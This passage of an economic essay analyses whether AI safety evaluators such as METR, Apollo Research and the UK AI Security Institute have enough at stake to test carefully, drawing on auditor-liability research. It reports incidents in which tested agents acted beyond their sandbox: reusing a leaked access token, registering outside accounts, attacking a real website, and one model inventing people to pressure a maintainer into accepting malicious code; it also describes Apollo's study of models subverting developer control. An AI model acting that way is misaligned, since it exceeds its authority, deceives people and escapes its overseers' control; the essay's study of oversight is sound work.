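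METR made a much smaller mistake in August 2025, when a graph in one of its blog posts showed a confidence interval from zero to zero, as if the result had no uncertainty. It published a corrected graph. Since then it has gained deeper access to several developers, and its donors have paid for more staff, so the correction does not seem to have harmed it.

The UK AI Security Institute had a more serious problem in 2026. OpenAI describes test runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol took unapproved actions outside a simulated network it was trying to get into. The model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet providers. The institute said one possible cause was that it had given the agents open internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. There is no public sign that the institute has lost funding, access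 or staff as a result.

It is probably good that admitting an error does evaluators so little harm, because they then have less reason to hide their mistakes. But these cases are weak evidence about the reputational bond, because nobody caught METR or the institute hiding a finding to please a developer or doing much less work than it had claimed. The threat that donors would abandon an evaluator for serious misconduct remains plausible but untested.

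### Apollo inside OpenAI

Evaluators used to do much of their testing on nearly finished models, shortly before release. For instance, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and earlier versions of the same model. The assessment found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is not enough. Earlier that year, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo pointed out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. A model might also do serious damage inside the company before its release. To find such problems, evaluators need to see how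 a developer trains and uses its models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outsiders "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They would study whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Tests of a released model could not answer most of these questions, so the work should be much more valuable than Apollo's earlier evaluations.

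It also gives OpenAI much more to take away from Apollo. Six people working for four months is two years of one person's work, much of it spent learning systems that exist only at OpenAI. Such knowledge makes an auditor hard to replace, but OpenAI is under less pressure to keep Apollo than a company is to keep its auditor. OpenAI has three other assessors, and no law would require it to replace one that left.

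OpenAI also controls much of what the team can learn and publish. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

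Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

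Transluce, a nonprofit in the same programme, took no payment but accepted a similar dependence on OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If Transluce wants that work, it has a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI during the pilot.

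Apollo has criticised its pilot with OpenAI. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research had warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. It later said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

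Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the complaint is evidence that Apollo is willing to annoy a developer whose cooperation it needs. Apollo may also have judged that staying silent would hurt its reputation more than complaining. If it published a weak report labelled as an embedded evaluation, readers might blame Apollo for gaps that OpenAI had created.

Apollo had secured the right to describe the limits of its work in public. This gives it some power, because a developer that narrows an evaluator's access can no longer count on keeping it quiet. Reporters covered the dispute less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, and they set Apollo's complaint beside Altman's promise.

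## What happens when the harm exceeds everything the evaluator owns?

An evaluator with $20 million to lose can lose no more by missing a $10 billion disaster than by missing a $20 million one. Economists who study accident law call such an organisation judgment-proof, because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. They are referring to money that a court could take, but the same reasoning applies to a reputational bond, which also has an upper limit. For METR, that limit was probably between $16 million and $31 million in 2024.

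In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes a person with $30,000 who could cause an accident with a liability of $100,000. This person will behave exactly as if the liability were $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. Summers (1983) had already analysed how this weakens the motive to take care in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*. Shavell's model added insurance and the decision whether to do something dangerous at all.

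### How a limited stake reduces care

Suppose a new AI model has a 0.2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and $1 million of extra testing would cut that chance to 0.1%. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm (0.1% of $10 billion), ten times what it costs. But an evaluator with $20 million at stake reduces its own expected loss by only 0.1% of $20 million, which is $20,000. A selfish evaluator will not spend $1 million to save $20,000, and would need $1 billion at stake to break even.

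The general rule is simple. Write x for the money spent on testing, p(x) for the chance of a disaster after that testing, D for the harm and A for the most the evaluator can lose. Society does best when x + p(x)D is as small as possible. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the condition for this as

1 + p′(x)D = 0,

where p′(x) is the change in the chance of disaster from one more dollar of testing. In words, testing should stop when the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. If A is smaller than D, a selfish evaluator instead follows

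1 + p′(x)A = 0,

and stops when the next dollar would save it only a dollar of its own expected loss.

If each further $1 million of testing halved the remaining chance of disaster, starting from 0.2%, the evaluator's choice would depend on its stake like this:

| Most the evaluator can lose | Extra testing it chooses | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | None | 0.2% |
| $500m | None | 0.2% |
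| $1bn | $0.5m | 0.14% |
| $2bn | $1.5m | 0.07% |
| $5bn | $2.8m | 0.03% |
| $10bn or more | $3.8m | 0.014% |

Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally when injurers must pay for any harm they cause. Injurers whose assets fall below some level take no care, and above that level their care rises with their assets.

Miceli and Segerson discuss an exception, which Beard discovered in 1990. An injurer who expects to lose everything in an accident may spend freely on precautions, even more than society would want, because a court cannot take money already spent. But the effect is proportional to the probability of the accident. At a 0.2% chance of disaster, it lowers the expected cost of a dollar of testing by a fifth of a cent.

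Limited assets weaken the incentive to take care more when care would make a disaster smaller rather than less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish injurers who cannot pay in full from those who may never face a court, because the two can behave differently. Suppose better testing would lead a developer to add safeguards that cut the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. If the disaster happened, an evaluator that could pay in full and had a one in ten chance of having to pay would save $500 million on average. An evaluator with $20 million would save nothing, because if it had to pay, it would lose the whole $20 million in either case.

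Shavell also showed that people with few assets take up dangerous activities too readily. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, an evaluator might agree to vouch for models it is not equipped to judge. If its approval led to the release of the model in the example, the expected harm would be $20 million, but the evaluator's expected loss would be $40,000. A small fee or a little prestige would be enough to make the work attractive.

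A selfish evaluator is also unlikely to buy insurance for harm it cannot pay for. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Governments can make cover compulsory, but Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this improves care mainly when insurers can observe how much care is taken.

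### Does it help to forgive careful work?

The example so far has assumed strict liability, under which the evaluator loses its stake whenever disaster strikes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so careful work removes the threat instead of just making it less likely. In the example, an evaluator that skips the testing has a 0.2% chance of losing its stake, and one that does the testing has none. Spending the $1 million on testing is then worthwhile for an evaluator with $500 million at stake, half as much as under strict liability.

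Reputation works like strict liability if readers abandon every evaluator that approved a model that later caused a disaster. It works more like negligence if they first ask whether the evaluator's work was careful, and the same bond then has more effect. But $500 million is still 25 times what the evaluator in the example has to lose.

Even this advantage may disappear. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless injurer can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. The extra testing in the example prevents only half of the disasters. If the evaluator loses its stake only in the half that testing would have prevented, skipping the test carries a 0.1% risk of losing it instead of 0.2%, and the necessary stake rises back to $1 billion. In practice, it would be hard to prove whether testing would have prevented a given disaster, so an evaluator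 could nearly always argue that one more test would have missed the flaw too.

Setting the standard of care too high may also be a mistake. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that lowering the standard can make a poor injurer more careful. The evaluator with $20 million at stake would pay up to $40,000, its expected loss if it does nothing, to meet a standard that spared it all blame. If the standard cost $1 million to meet, the evaluator would ignore it and do no extra testing. Lowering the standard could therefore get $40,000 of extra testing, though that is still far less than a $10 billion risk warrants.

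### Why a bond can stop an evaluator from giving way but not from skimping

An evaluator that has already found a problem is in a different position. To keep it from burying the finding, the bond only has to be larger than the evaluator's gain divided by the detection probability. Suppose a developer offers a favour worth $1 million for softening a report, and there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, perhaps through an email or a former employee. Compare this with saving $1 million by leaving out the extra testing, when only a disaster would expose the omission:

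| Choice | Gain to the evaluator | Added chance of losing the bond | Bond needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening a known finding | $1m | 10% | $10m |
| Leaving out the extra testing | $1m | 0.1% | $1bn |

The first choice requires a bond of at least $10 million and the second requires at least $1 billion, so a $20 million bond is large enough only for the first.

The bond needed to keep an evaluator from giving way does not depend on the size of the harm, as long as the favour it is offered and the chance of discovery stay the same. But the harm does determine how many tests are worth running. A $1 million test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000, or of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. A selfish evaluator would run every worthwhile test only if its own stake were as large as the harm. If its stake is one five-hundredth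 of the harm, it runs only tests that prevent at least $500 of expected harm for each dollar they cost.

A small bond could still make the evaluator run a particular test it had promised, because an inspector could discover that the test was missing before any disaster occurred. If the inspector had a 10% chance of noticing, a bond of $10 million would be enough. But someone has to decide beforehand which tests to require, and fear for its reputation gives the evaluator little reason to propose expensive ones.

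A reputational bond that deters an evaluator only from yielding to the developer may even discourage it from looking for problems. An evaluator that finds something alarming must either report it and offend the developer or keep quiet and risk its reputation. It can avoid both by never running the test. Even an evaluator that is not very cynical might do this by choosing, from several reasonable lines of investigation, the ones least likely to cause trouble.

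Concern for other people can make up the difference, because it has no upper limit. Suppose the evaluator's managers mind each dollar of harm to others as much as losing ten cents themselves. The $1 million of testing is then worth $1.02 million to them, and only $20,000 of that comes from the $20 million bond. The staff's values therefore matter far more than the evaluator's reputation when the bond is small and the risk being tested for is catastrophic. But the evaluator still needs $1 million to do the testing, and METR's total spending in 2024 was only about eight times that.

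### How much a developer might pay

A small bond can stop an evaluator from giving in to a developer only if the reward for giving in is also small. Developers could afford very large rewards. If a leading developer had revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day, it would take in the equivalent of METR's entire 2024 spending in little more than an hour.

Revenue is not profit, and a delay to one model would cost the developer only part of its sales. But if postponing a new model for a month cost it 5% of that month's revenue, the loss would be about $280 million. A selfish evaluator with a $20 million bond and a 10% chance of discovery would refuse favours worth up to $2 million. It would need a $2.8 billion bond to refuse a favour worth $280 million at the same chance of discovery. With only $20 million at stake, it would accept that favour even if discovery were certain.

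A developer would pay that much only to somebody who could delay the model, and at present evaluators generally cannot. A critical report may embarrass a company or alarm regulators, but the company usually decides when to release. If the law required an evaluator's approval before release, that approval would become much more valuable, and so would the evaluator's favour. Regulators who gave evaluators this power would need to strengthen the safeguards against pressure at the same time.

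Secretly paying an evaluator to falsify a finding would also probably be bribery or fraud, and Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. A payment of $280 million would be hard to hide. METR refuses money from AI companies, which makes even a small payment harder to hide, because an accountant or journalist who found one would know that something was wrong.

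Access to models and information remains a source of temptation. If donors support an evaluator for what it can do with that access, the temptation is worth only a share of the evaluator's own franchise, and it does not grow just because the developer's revenue doubles.

Evaluators that sell other products to developers have no such protection. A developer with billions in revenue could buy $10 million of monitoring software from one of them. If the evaluator's bond were $20 million and most of that $10 million were profit, a selfish evaluator would soften a report to win the order unless it faced a nearly 50% chance of discovery. But discovery would be unlikely, because the purchase would be legal and perhaps sensible, so nobody would think it odd.

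A developer has its own reason to want honest tests. It may have far more than $1 billion to lose from a disaster, in which case the $1 million of testing is worth paying for. This suggests that developers and evaluators should often agree about how much testing to do. They are more likely to disagree about whether to disclose the results, since a developer can benefit from learning about a flaw without wanting the public, its customers or a rival to know about it.

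### What auditors stand to lose in court

Audit firms have faced this problem for decades, and they have much more money at risk than AI evaluators. The standard model, from Dye's *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993), treats an auditor's wealth as a bond. Unlike a reputational bond, this wealth can go to the people a bad audit hurts. In Dye's model, the fee therefore buys both the information in the audit and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit is substandard. The model also predicts that richer auditors do better audits.

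Jiang, He and Wang, in *Partner wealth and audit quality*, tested the prediction on individual American partners. They used property records to find the houses of 2,287 partners, which were worth $1.34 million on average, more than three times what a typical partner had invested in the firm. Partners with more valuable houses had fewer clients that later corrected material errors. Such corrections were 0.7 percentage points less likely for each standard deviation increase in house value, or 22% of their average rate.

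Jiang and colleagues found that audit partners who had gained more from changes in property prices did better audits. They separated these gains and losses from the rest of each partner's housing wealth because better auditors might earn more and buy bigger houses. The gains and losses had no significant connection with signs of competence such as working for a Big Four firm or leading an office. This is fairly good evidence that people take more care when they have more to lose, though a small Belgian study that they cite found no significant effect of partners' wealth.

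The partners seem to respond to stakes far smaller than the harm a bad audit can do. A partner with a $1.34 million house could not repay the investors in a large listed company, yet more valuable houses are associated with fewer errors. In the simple model, an auditor with so little at stake might take no care at all. Real partners already take some care because of training, rules and conscience, and the fear of losing a house apparently adds to it. The study does not show whether this combined level of care is enough.

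Large audit firms can pay sums that would bankrupt any AI evaluator. In 2018, an American judge ordered PwC to pay $625.3 million to the federal deposit insurer over the failure of Colonial Bank. The D&O Diary reports that this has been described as the largest judgment ever against an American audit firm. PwC settled the following year for $335 million, less than 1% of its worldwide network's revenue of roughly $42 billion that year, although the American firm is only part of that network. Ernst & Young also paid $335 million, to shareholders of Cendant, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y agrees massive payout to settle Cendant audit dispute*. Cendant had agreed to pay them $2.83 billion, so the auditor provided about a tenth of the total.

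Even the largest firms could not cover the worst cases. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) cites an estimate by London Economics (2006) that an award of €200 million to €400 million could bring down one of the Big Four in Britain, and €30 million to €40 million could bring down a smaller firm. Six claims against British auditors at the time each exceeded €250 million.

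### Did limits on liability make audits worse?

Governments have responded to such claims by letting auditors protect some of their wealth. In a traditional partnership, one partner's negligence can cost every partner their savings. In a limited liability partnership, the firm can still lose everything it owns, but only the negligent partner's personal wealth is at risk. Lennox and Li give the example of a firm with $50 million that loses a $150 million lawsuit. The partners in a traditional partnership would have to pay up to $100 million personally, while innocent partners in a limited liability partnership would owe none of that shortfall.

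If a smaller stake makes auditors less careful, audits should have got worse when firms made this change, which Britain first allowed in 2001. Lennox and Li compared 38 audit firms that switched with others that did not, and found no significant change in audit quality, fees or market share. But the firms that switched took on a larger proportion of listed companies, which are riskier to audit than private ones. Lennox and Li therefore found only one of the two effects that Shavell's theory predicts, more dangerous activity but not less care.

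One reason may be that the reform did not protect the partner who did the bad work. It may also have made partners more careful about their own audits but less watchful of their colleagues', with the two effects cancelling out. Lennox and Li suggest that reputation could also be keeping standards up. Their results are consistent with that, but they did not measure the value of any firm's reputation.

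Chinese evidence points the other way. Lennox and Li describe a study by Firth and colleagues of audits between 2000 and 2004, when some Chinese audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability and others were companies whose owners risked only what they had invested. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. From 2010, China required audit firms that were companies to become limited liability partnerships, which removed the limit on what a negligent auditor could lose. He, Pan and Tian, in *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour*, found that auditors then became more likely to issue modified opinions. The result could differ from Britain's because the Chinese change affected the person who had done the audit, while the British change did not. Chinese courts and regulators may also have been weaker to begin with, so that personal liability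 mattered more.

Several European countries went further and capped what an auditor must pay. *The Effect of Limiting Auditors' Liability on Audit Quality* compared 1,174 listed companies in six European countries in 2008 and found no evidence that caps affected how much companies managed their earnings. This is weak evidence, because it covers a single year and countries with and without caps differ in many other ways. Copenhagen Business School's *Financial consequences of accountant's liability* describes the European results as mixed, whereas most studies of caps have supported the idea that an auditor's wealth matters.

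The judgment-proof problem is one possible explanation for the weak results. A legal cap reduces what an auditor can lose only if it is lower than what the auditor could have paid anyway. If a firm would collapse after an award of €300 million, a cap of €400 million changes nothing for it. Auditors can also reduce what plaintiffs can recover without becoming poorer themselves. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that when the law allows auditors to form companies, the richest will do so and move wealth out of the firm, beyond plaintiffs' reach.

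Germany caps auditors' liability for negligence but not for deliberate breaches of duty, according to ICAEW's *Auditor liability limitation outside the UK*. The cap therefore protects an auditor who carelessly overlooks a fraud, but not one who finds it and signs the accounts anyway. The United States does not let auditors limit their liability even for negligence.

### Could anyone sue an AI evaluator?

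People outside the industry don't know how far AI evaluators have limited their liability by contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator that charges nothing and has small reserves has good reason to ask for a clause excluding or limiting its liability, and a developer has little reason to refuse. Such a clause would bind only the parties that signed the contract, which would not include most victims of a dangerous model.

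Those victims would probably also have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, that its work fell below a reasonable standard, and that better work would have prevented the harm. The field has few agreed standards for judging the work, and the last point is as hard to prove here as in the example of the missing test. The evaluator may also have warned readers not to rely too heavily on its conclusions, as METR did with its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no well-known case in which a court has made an AI evaluator pay damages for missing a danger.

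Most evaluators are also too poor to be worth suing. Miceli and Segerson show that victims will not go to court if the injurer's assets, after its own legal costs, would not cover the victims' legal costs. If a trial cost each side $3 million, an evaluator with reserves of $5 million would have $2 million left for the victims, who would lose $1 million even if they won. The people who work for an evaluator usually have less at risk than a negligent audit partner does, because their employer is normally a charity or a company and they are not liable for its debts.

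The developer is the party best placed to sue an evaluator. It has a signed contract, can afford lawyers, and may easily be able to show who had access to any confidential information that leaks. So the law probably gives evaluators a stronger reason to protect a developer's secrets than to find the flaws in its models. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators that act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed so that victims still have someone to hold liable. This would make honest evaluators less afraid to publish their findings. For evaluators tempted to skimp on testing, it would work like a negligence rule, and one with $20 million at stake would still have little reason of its own to pay for expensive tests.

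## Does reputation still deter if the failure would end the market?

Reputation still deters a little when a disaster would end the market, because an evaluator that lets it happen loses its future income. But careful evaluators lose theirs as well, so being careful protects an evaluator's income only to the extent that it makes the disaster less likely. The bond consists of future income, so it also shrinks if the market might end for some other reason.

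### When everyone knows the last year

Klein and Leffler point out that if customers know which year is the last, the last-period problem destroys trust in all the earlier years too.

Suppose everyone knows that the audit firm with 20 clients will close after three years. In the third year, skimping saves it $8 million and puts nothing at risk, so a selfish firm will skimp. A higher fee does not help, because the firm collects it either way. Clients expect careless audits that year, so they each pay only $500,000, which is what a careless audit costs. The firm will therefore make no profit in the third year however well it behaves in the second, so it skimps in the second year too, and clients again pay only $500,000. The same reasoning applies to the first year, so the firm never sells a careful audit.

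This depends on clients thinking several steps ahead. If they trusted the firm until it cheated them, the firm would do best to work carefully for the first two years, earning $2 million each year, and then skimp in the third for $10 million. It would earn $14 million before interest, compared with $10 million from skimping in the first year.

People in laboratory games behave more like these trusting clients, at least at first. Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had students play a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each match lasted a known ten rounds. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then stopped. As they played more matches, they planned to stop earlier, so trust unraveled, but slowly. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under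 the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of known length with games of the same expected length that could end at random after any round. People cooperated more when the end was random.

Auditors also have final years, because many countries make the engagement partner hand over a client after a fixed number of years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that partners in China took more care in the final year, although one might expect them to take less. Clients made more corrections to their draft accounts that year. A departing partner has less to gain by giving way, because the client cannot offer them more years of work, and more chance of being found out, because a successor will soon be reading the files.

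Retirement is closer to a true last period, because it ends the partner's whole career. In *Auditor-in-charge characteristics and going-concern reporting*, Sundgren and Svanström (2014) studied Swedish companies that went bankrupt and found that older auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might fail. That fits the theory, but older auditors may differ in other ways, such as how recently they trained.

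### When the end could come in any year

An uncertain end weakens deterrence much less than a known one. Klein and Leffler argue that a premium can still keep firms honest if customers know that every firm will close someday but cannot name a date by which it must have closed. Firms will cheat the customers who happen to buy in their last period, but paying for quality can still be worthwhile on average.

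For this to work, the seller should not know much more than its customers about the end of the market. AI evaluators may not meet this condition, because someone who has tested an unreleased model might realise long before donors do that the market is about to change.

The effect on the bond is easy to calculate. Write m for the yearly premium income, r for the discount rate and h for the yearly rate at which the market might end. Income t years from now is worth e^(−rt) as much as income today, and the chance that the market still exists by then is e^(−ht). Adding up the income over all future years gives

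franchise value = m ÷ (r + h).

The risk of an ending therefore works exactly like extra impatience. The table shows the effect on the audit firm, which earns a premium of $2 million a year and could save $8 million by skimping for a year, at a discount rate of 10%:

| Yearly rate of ending (h) | Average wait for the end | Franchise value | Chance of discovery needed to deter skimping | Premium per client needed if discovery is certain |
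|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | $20m | 40% | $40,000 |
| 3% | 33 years | $15.4m | 52% | $52,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | $10m | 80% | $80,000 |
| 15% | 6.7 years | $8m | 100% | $100,000 |
| 30% | 3.3 years | $5m | Even certain discovery is not enough | $160,000 |

(A rate of 10% means a chance of about 9.5% in any one year, and a rate of 30% means about 26%.)

Slow discovery weakens the deterrent further, because the market has to survive until somebody notices the bad work. If that takes three years, the threatened loss is worth $14.8 million today when h is zero, but only $1.5 million when h is 30%.

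*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023. Their combined answers implied a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Both figures work out to a little under 3% a year, which is one possible value of h for AI evaluation. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and many people in the field now expect upheaval much sooner. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". Someone who sees an even chance that the market will end within three years would use an h of about 23%, which would cut the audit firm's franchise to $6 million.

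But upheaval might not end the market, and it could make trusted evaluators more valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the global market for checking AI systems could reach as much as $276 billion by 2030. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest if it expects demand to grow, because it has more future income to protect. If the audit firm's premium income grew by 20% a year, its franchise would be worth $10 million instead of $5 million at an h of 30%.

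The risk that the market will end reduces the bond less if an evaluator expects only a few years of support. The higher estimate of METR's bond, $31 million, counted five years of donations. An h of 30% would cut it by half, to about $15 million, instead of by three quarters.

Whether reputation deters an evaluator depends on what its managers believe. If they are convinced that the market will soon end, they have little financial reason to protect the organisation's reputation, even if they are wrong.

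### When the failure itself is the end

Reputation can still have some deterrent effect when missing a problem would end the market, even if nobody would be left to punish the evaluator. An evaluator with $20 million of future income would lose all of it if the market disappeared, whether or not anyone blamed the evaluator.

A disaster that ends the market would leave careful evaluators no better off than careless ones. After an ordinary scandal, clients and donors can leave the careless evaluator for its rivals, and a court may make it pay damages. If the market ends, careful evaluators lose everything too, no business moves to them, and there may be no court to award damages.

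Take the evaluator that could spend $1 million on extra testing to reduce the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Its expected loss from leaving out the testing depends on what happens after a disaster:

| After the disaster | Expected loss from leaving out the testing |
|---|---|
| The market survives and punishes only careless evaluators | $40,000 |
| The market survives and abandons any evaluator that approved the model | $20,000 |
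| The market survives, but traces careless work only one time in ten | $4,000 |
| The market ends | $20,000 |

If the market ends, the evaluator's expected loss is

(chance of disaster if careless − chance if careful) × franchise value.

This threat is the same as under strict liability. It is half as strong as the threat from a market that punishes only careless evaluators, but five times as strong as the threat from one that rarely finds out who was careless, because the end of the market hurts the evaluator even if nobody investigates. These sums are all far below $1 million, so a selfish evaluator would skip the testing in every case. The small size of the bond is a much bigger problem here than the lack of anyone to enforce it.

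The threat shrinks further if the market might also end for reasons unrelated to the failure. If it might do so at a rate of 30% a year, the franchise's value falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the threat in the last row of the table falls from $20,000 to $5,000.

Other evaluators would also suffer. Klein and Leffler observe that when customers cannot tell firms apart, one firm's bad work reduces future sales for the whole industry. A disaster that ends the market does the same even if everyone knows which firm was responsible. With ten evaluators worth $20 million each, one evaluator's extra testing would protect $200 million of franchise value, but it has a financial reason to protect only its own $20 million. Even acting together, the ten would gain only $200,000 from a test that costs $1 million.

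The evaluator's position is different if it has already found a grave flaw. Suppose hiding the flaw would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 11%. Hiding it would cost the evaluator an expected $2 million, even if no one could ever find out. A selfish evaluator would therefore refuse to hide the flaw for a favour worth $1 million, but would agree for one worth $5 million. So the prospect of the market ending gives an evaluator some reason to report a danger it knows about, but very little reason to look for one.

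Money saved by skimping would be worthless after a catastrophe, but this matters only if the catastrophe is likely. A 0.2% chance of catastrophe reduces the expected value of saving $1 million by $2,000. Even at a 50% chance, the expected value would be $500,000, and the managers might have spent the money before the disaster came.

A better reply is that the evaluator's staff want to stay alive. Suppose the disaster would kill all 50 of them, and each would give up $10 million to avoid certain death. Reducing the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $500,000 to them together, 25 times what the same reduction is worth as protection for the franchise. If each also valued one other person's life as much as their own, the total would double to $1 million, enough to cover the cost of the testing.

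This motive is strong, but it has the same weakness as a partner's share in a firm. A manager who thinks only of their own life would value the testing at $10,000. Some people at AI companies keep building systems they consider dangerous, even though their own lives are also at risk. They may think the risk is small, or that somebody else would take it anyway. An evaluator who believes another model will cause the disaster regardless has less reason to test this one carefully.

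A disaster could end the market without ending everything else. For instance, governments might respond to a terrible accident by banning advanced AI. The evaluators would all close, but newspapers, courts and other employers could still distinguish their careful staff from the careless ones. Personal reputation could therefore deter carelessness even though the organisation's reputation no longer mattered.

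### Can smaller failures provide the punishment?

If nobody can punish a careless evaluator after a catastrophe, people may still be able to punish it beforehand for smaller failures, which happen more often and which the market survives. Suppose skipping the $1 million of work raises the yearly chance of an embarrassing but minor failure from 5% to 15%. If such a failure cost the evaluator its whole $20 million franchise, skipping the work would save $1 million but have an expected cost of $2 million, so even a selfish evaluator would do the work.

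The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), when agents acted outside a simulated network, shows how far this is from what happens now. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

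The incident revealed much about how carefully AISI had been working. By its own account, it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Errors in some of the instructions also led agents to conclude that the task was impossible within the rules. The unapproved behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour and published its account a week later.

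AISI faced some consequences for this. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By 1 October, AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluation work. On 23 October, Anthropic published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour alongside AISI's follow-up investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

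AISI's influence does not seem to have suffered. On 12 October, AISI announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would play a key role in delivering the Prime Minister's commitment to work towards standards for the most capable AI systems.

AISI did lose access to some new models in September, but apparently for another reason. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to The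 Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The incident may have made American officials more cautious, but nothing they said publicly suggests it did. If their explanation is true, AISI's largest visible loss that autumn had nothing to do with the quality of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models and depends on developers' goodwill. An evaluator that can lose its access through no fault of its own has less reason to protect that access by working carefully.

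CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* describes an incident similar to AISI's on 29 July at Irregular, a commercial tester. A set-up error let OpenAI's models reach the public internet and attack a real website that they mistook for part of the test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported other incidents. AISI said that its choices about internet access and safety filters had been common practice. When the whole field makes the same mistake, developers and governments can't easily punish one evaluator by switching to a more careful one, and this problem would be worse if a failure ended the entire market.

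A two-month pause like AISI's is a weak deterrent on its own. METR spent about $1.4 million in an average two months of 2024. If an evaluator of that size wasted the whole sum during a pause, and skimping raised the yearly chance of such an incident by ten percentage points, the expected cost of skimping would be only $140,000. That is seven times the expected loss from the end of the market, but still far less than the $1 million saved.

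AISI found and disclosed this mistake itself, and harsher punishment would give evaluators more reason to hide theirs. Any penalty should therefore be much larger for an evaluator that hides a failure than for one that reports it.

The incident also showed only how well AISI contained the models it was testing. An evaluator could excel at that without looking hard for dangers in the models. A more relevant warning would be a serious flaw that an evaluator missed and ordinary users found a few weeks after the model's release. Even that would reveal little about flaws that appear only in a catastrophe.

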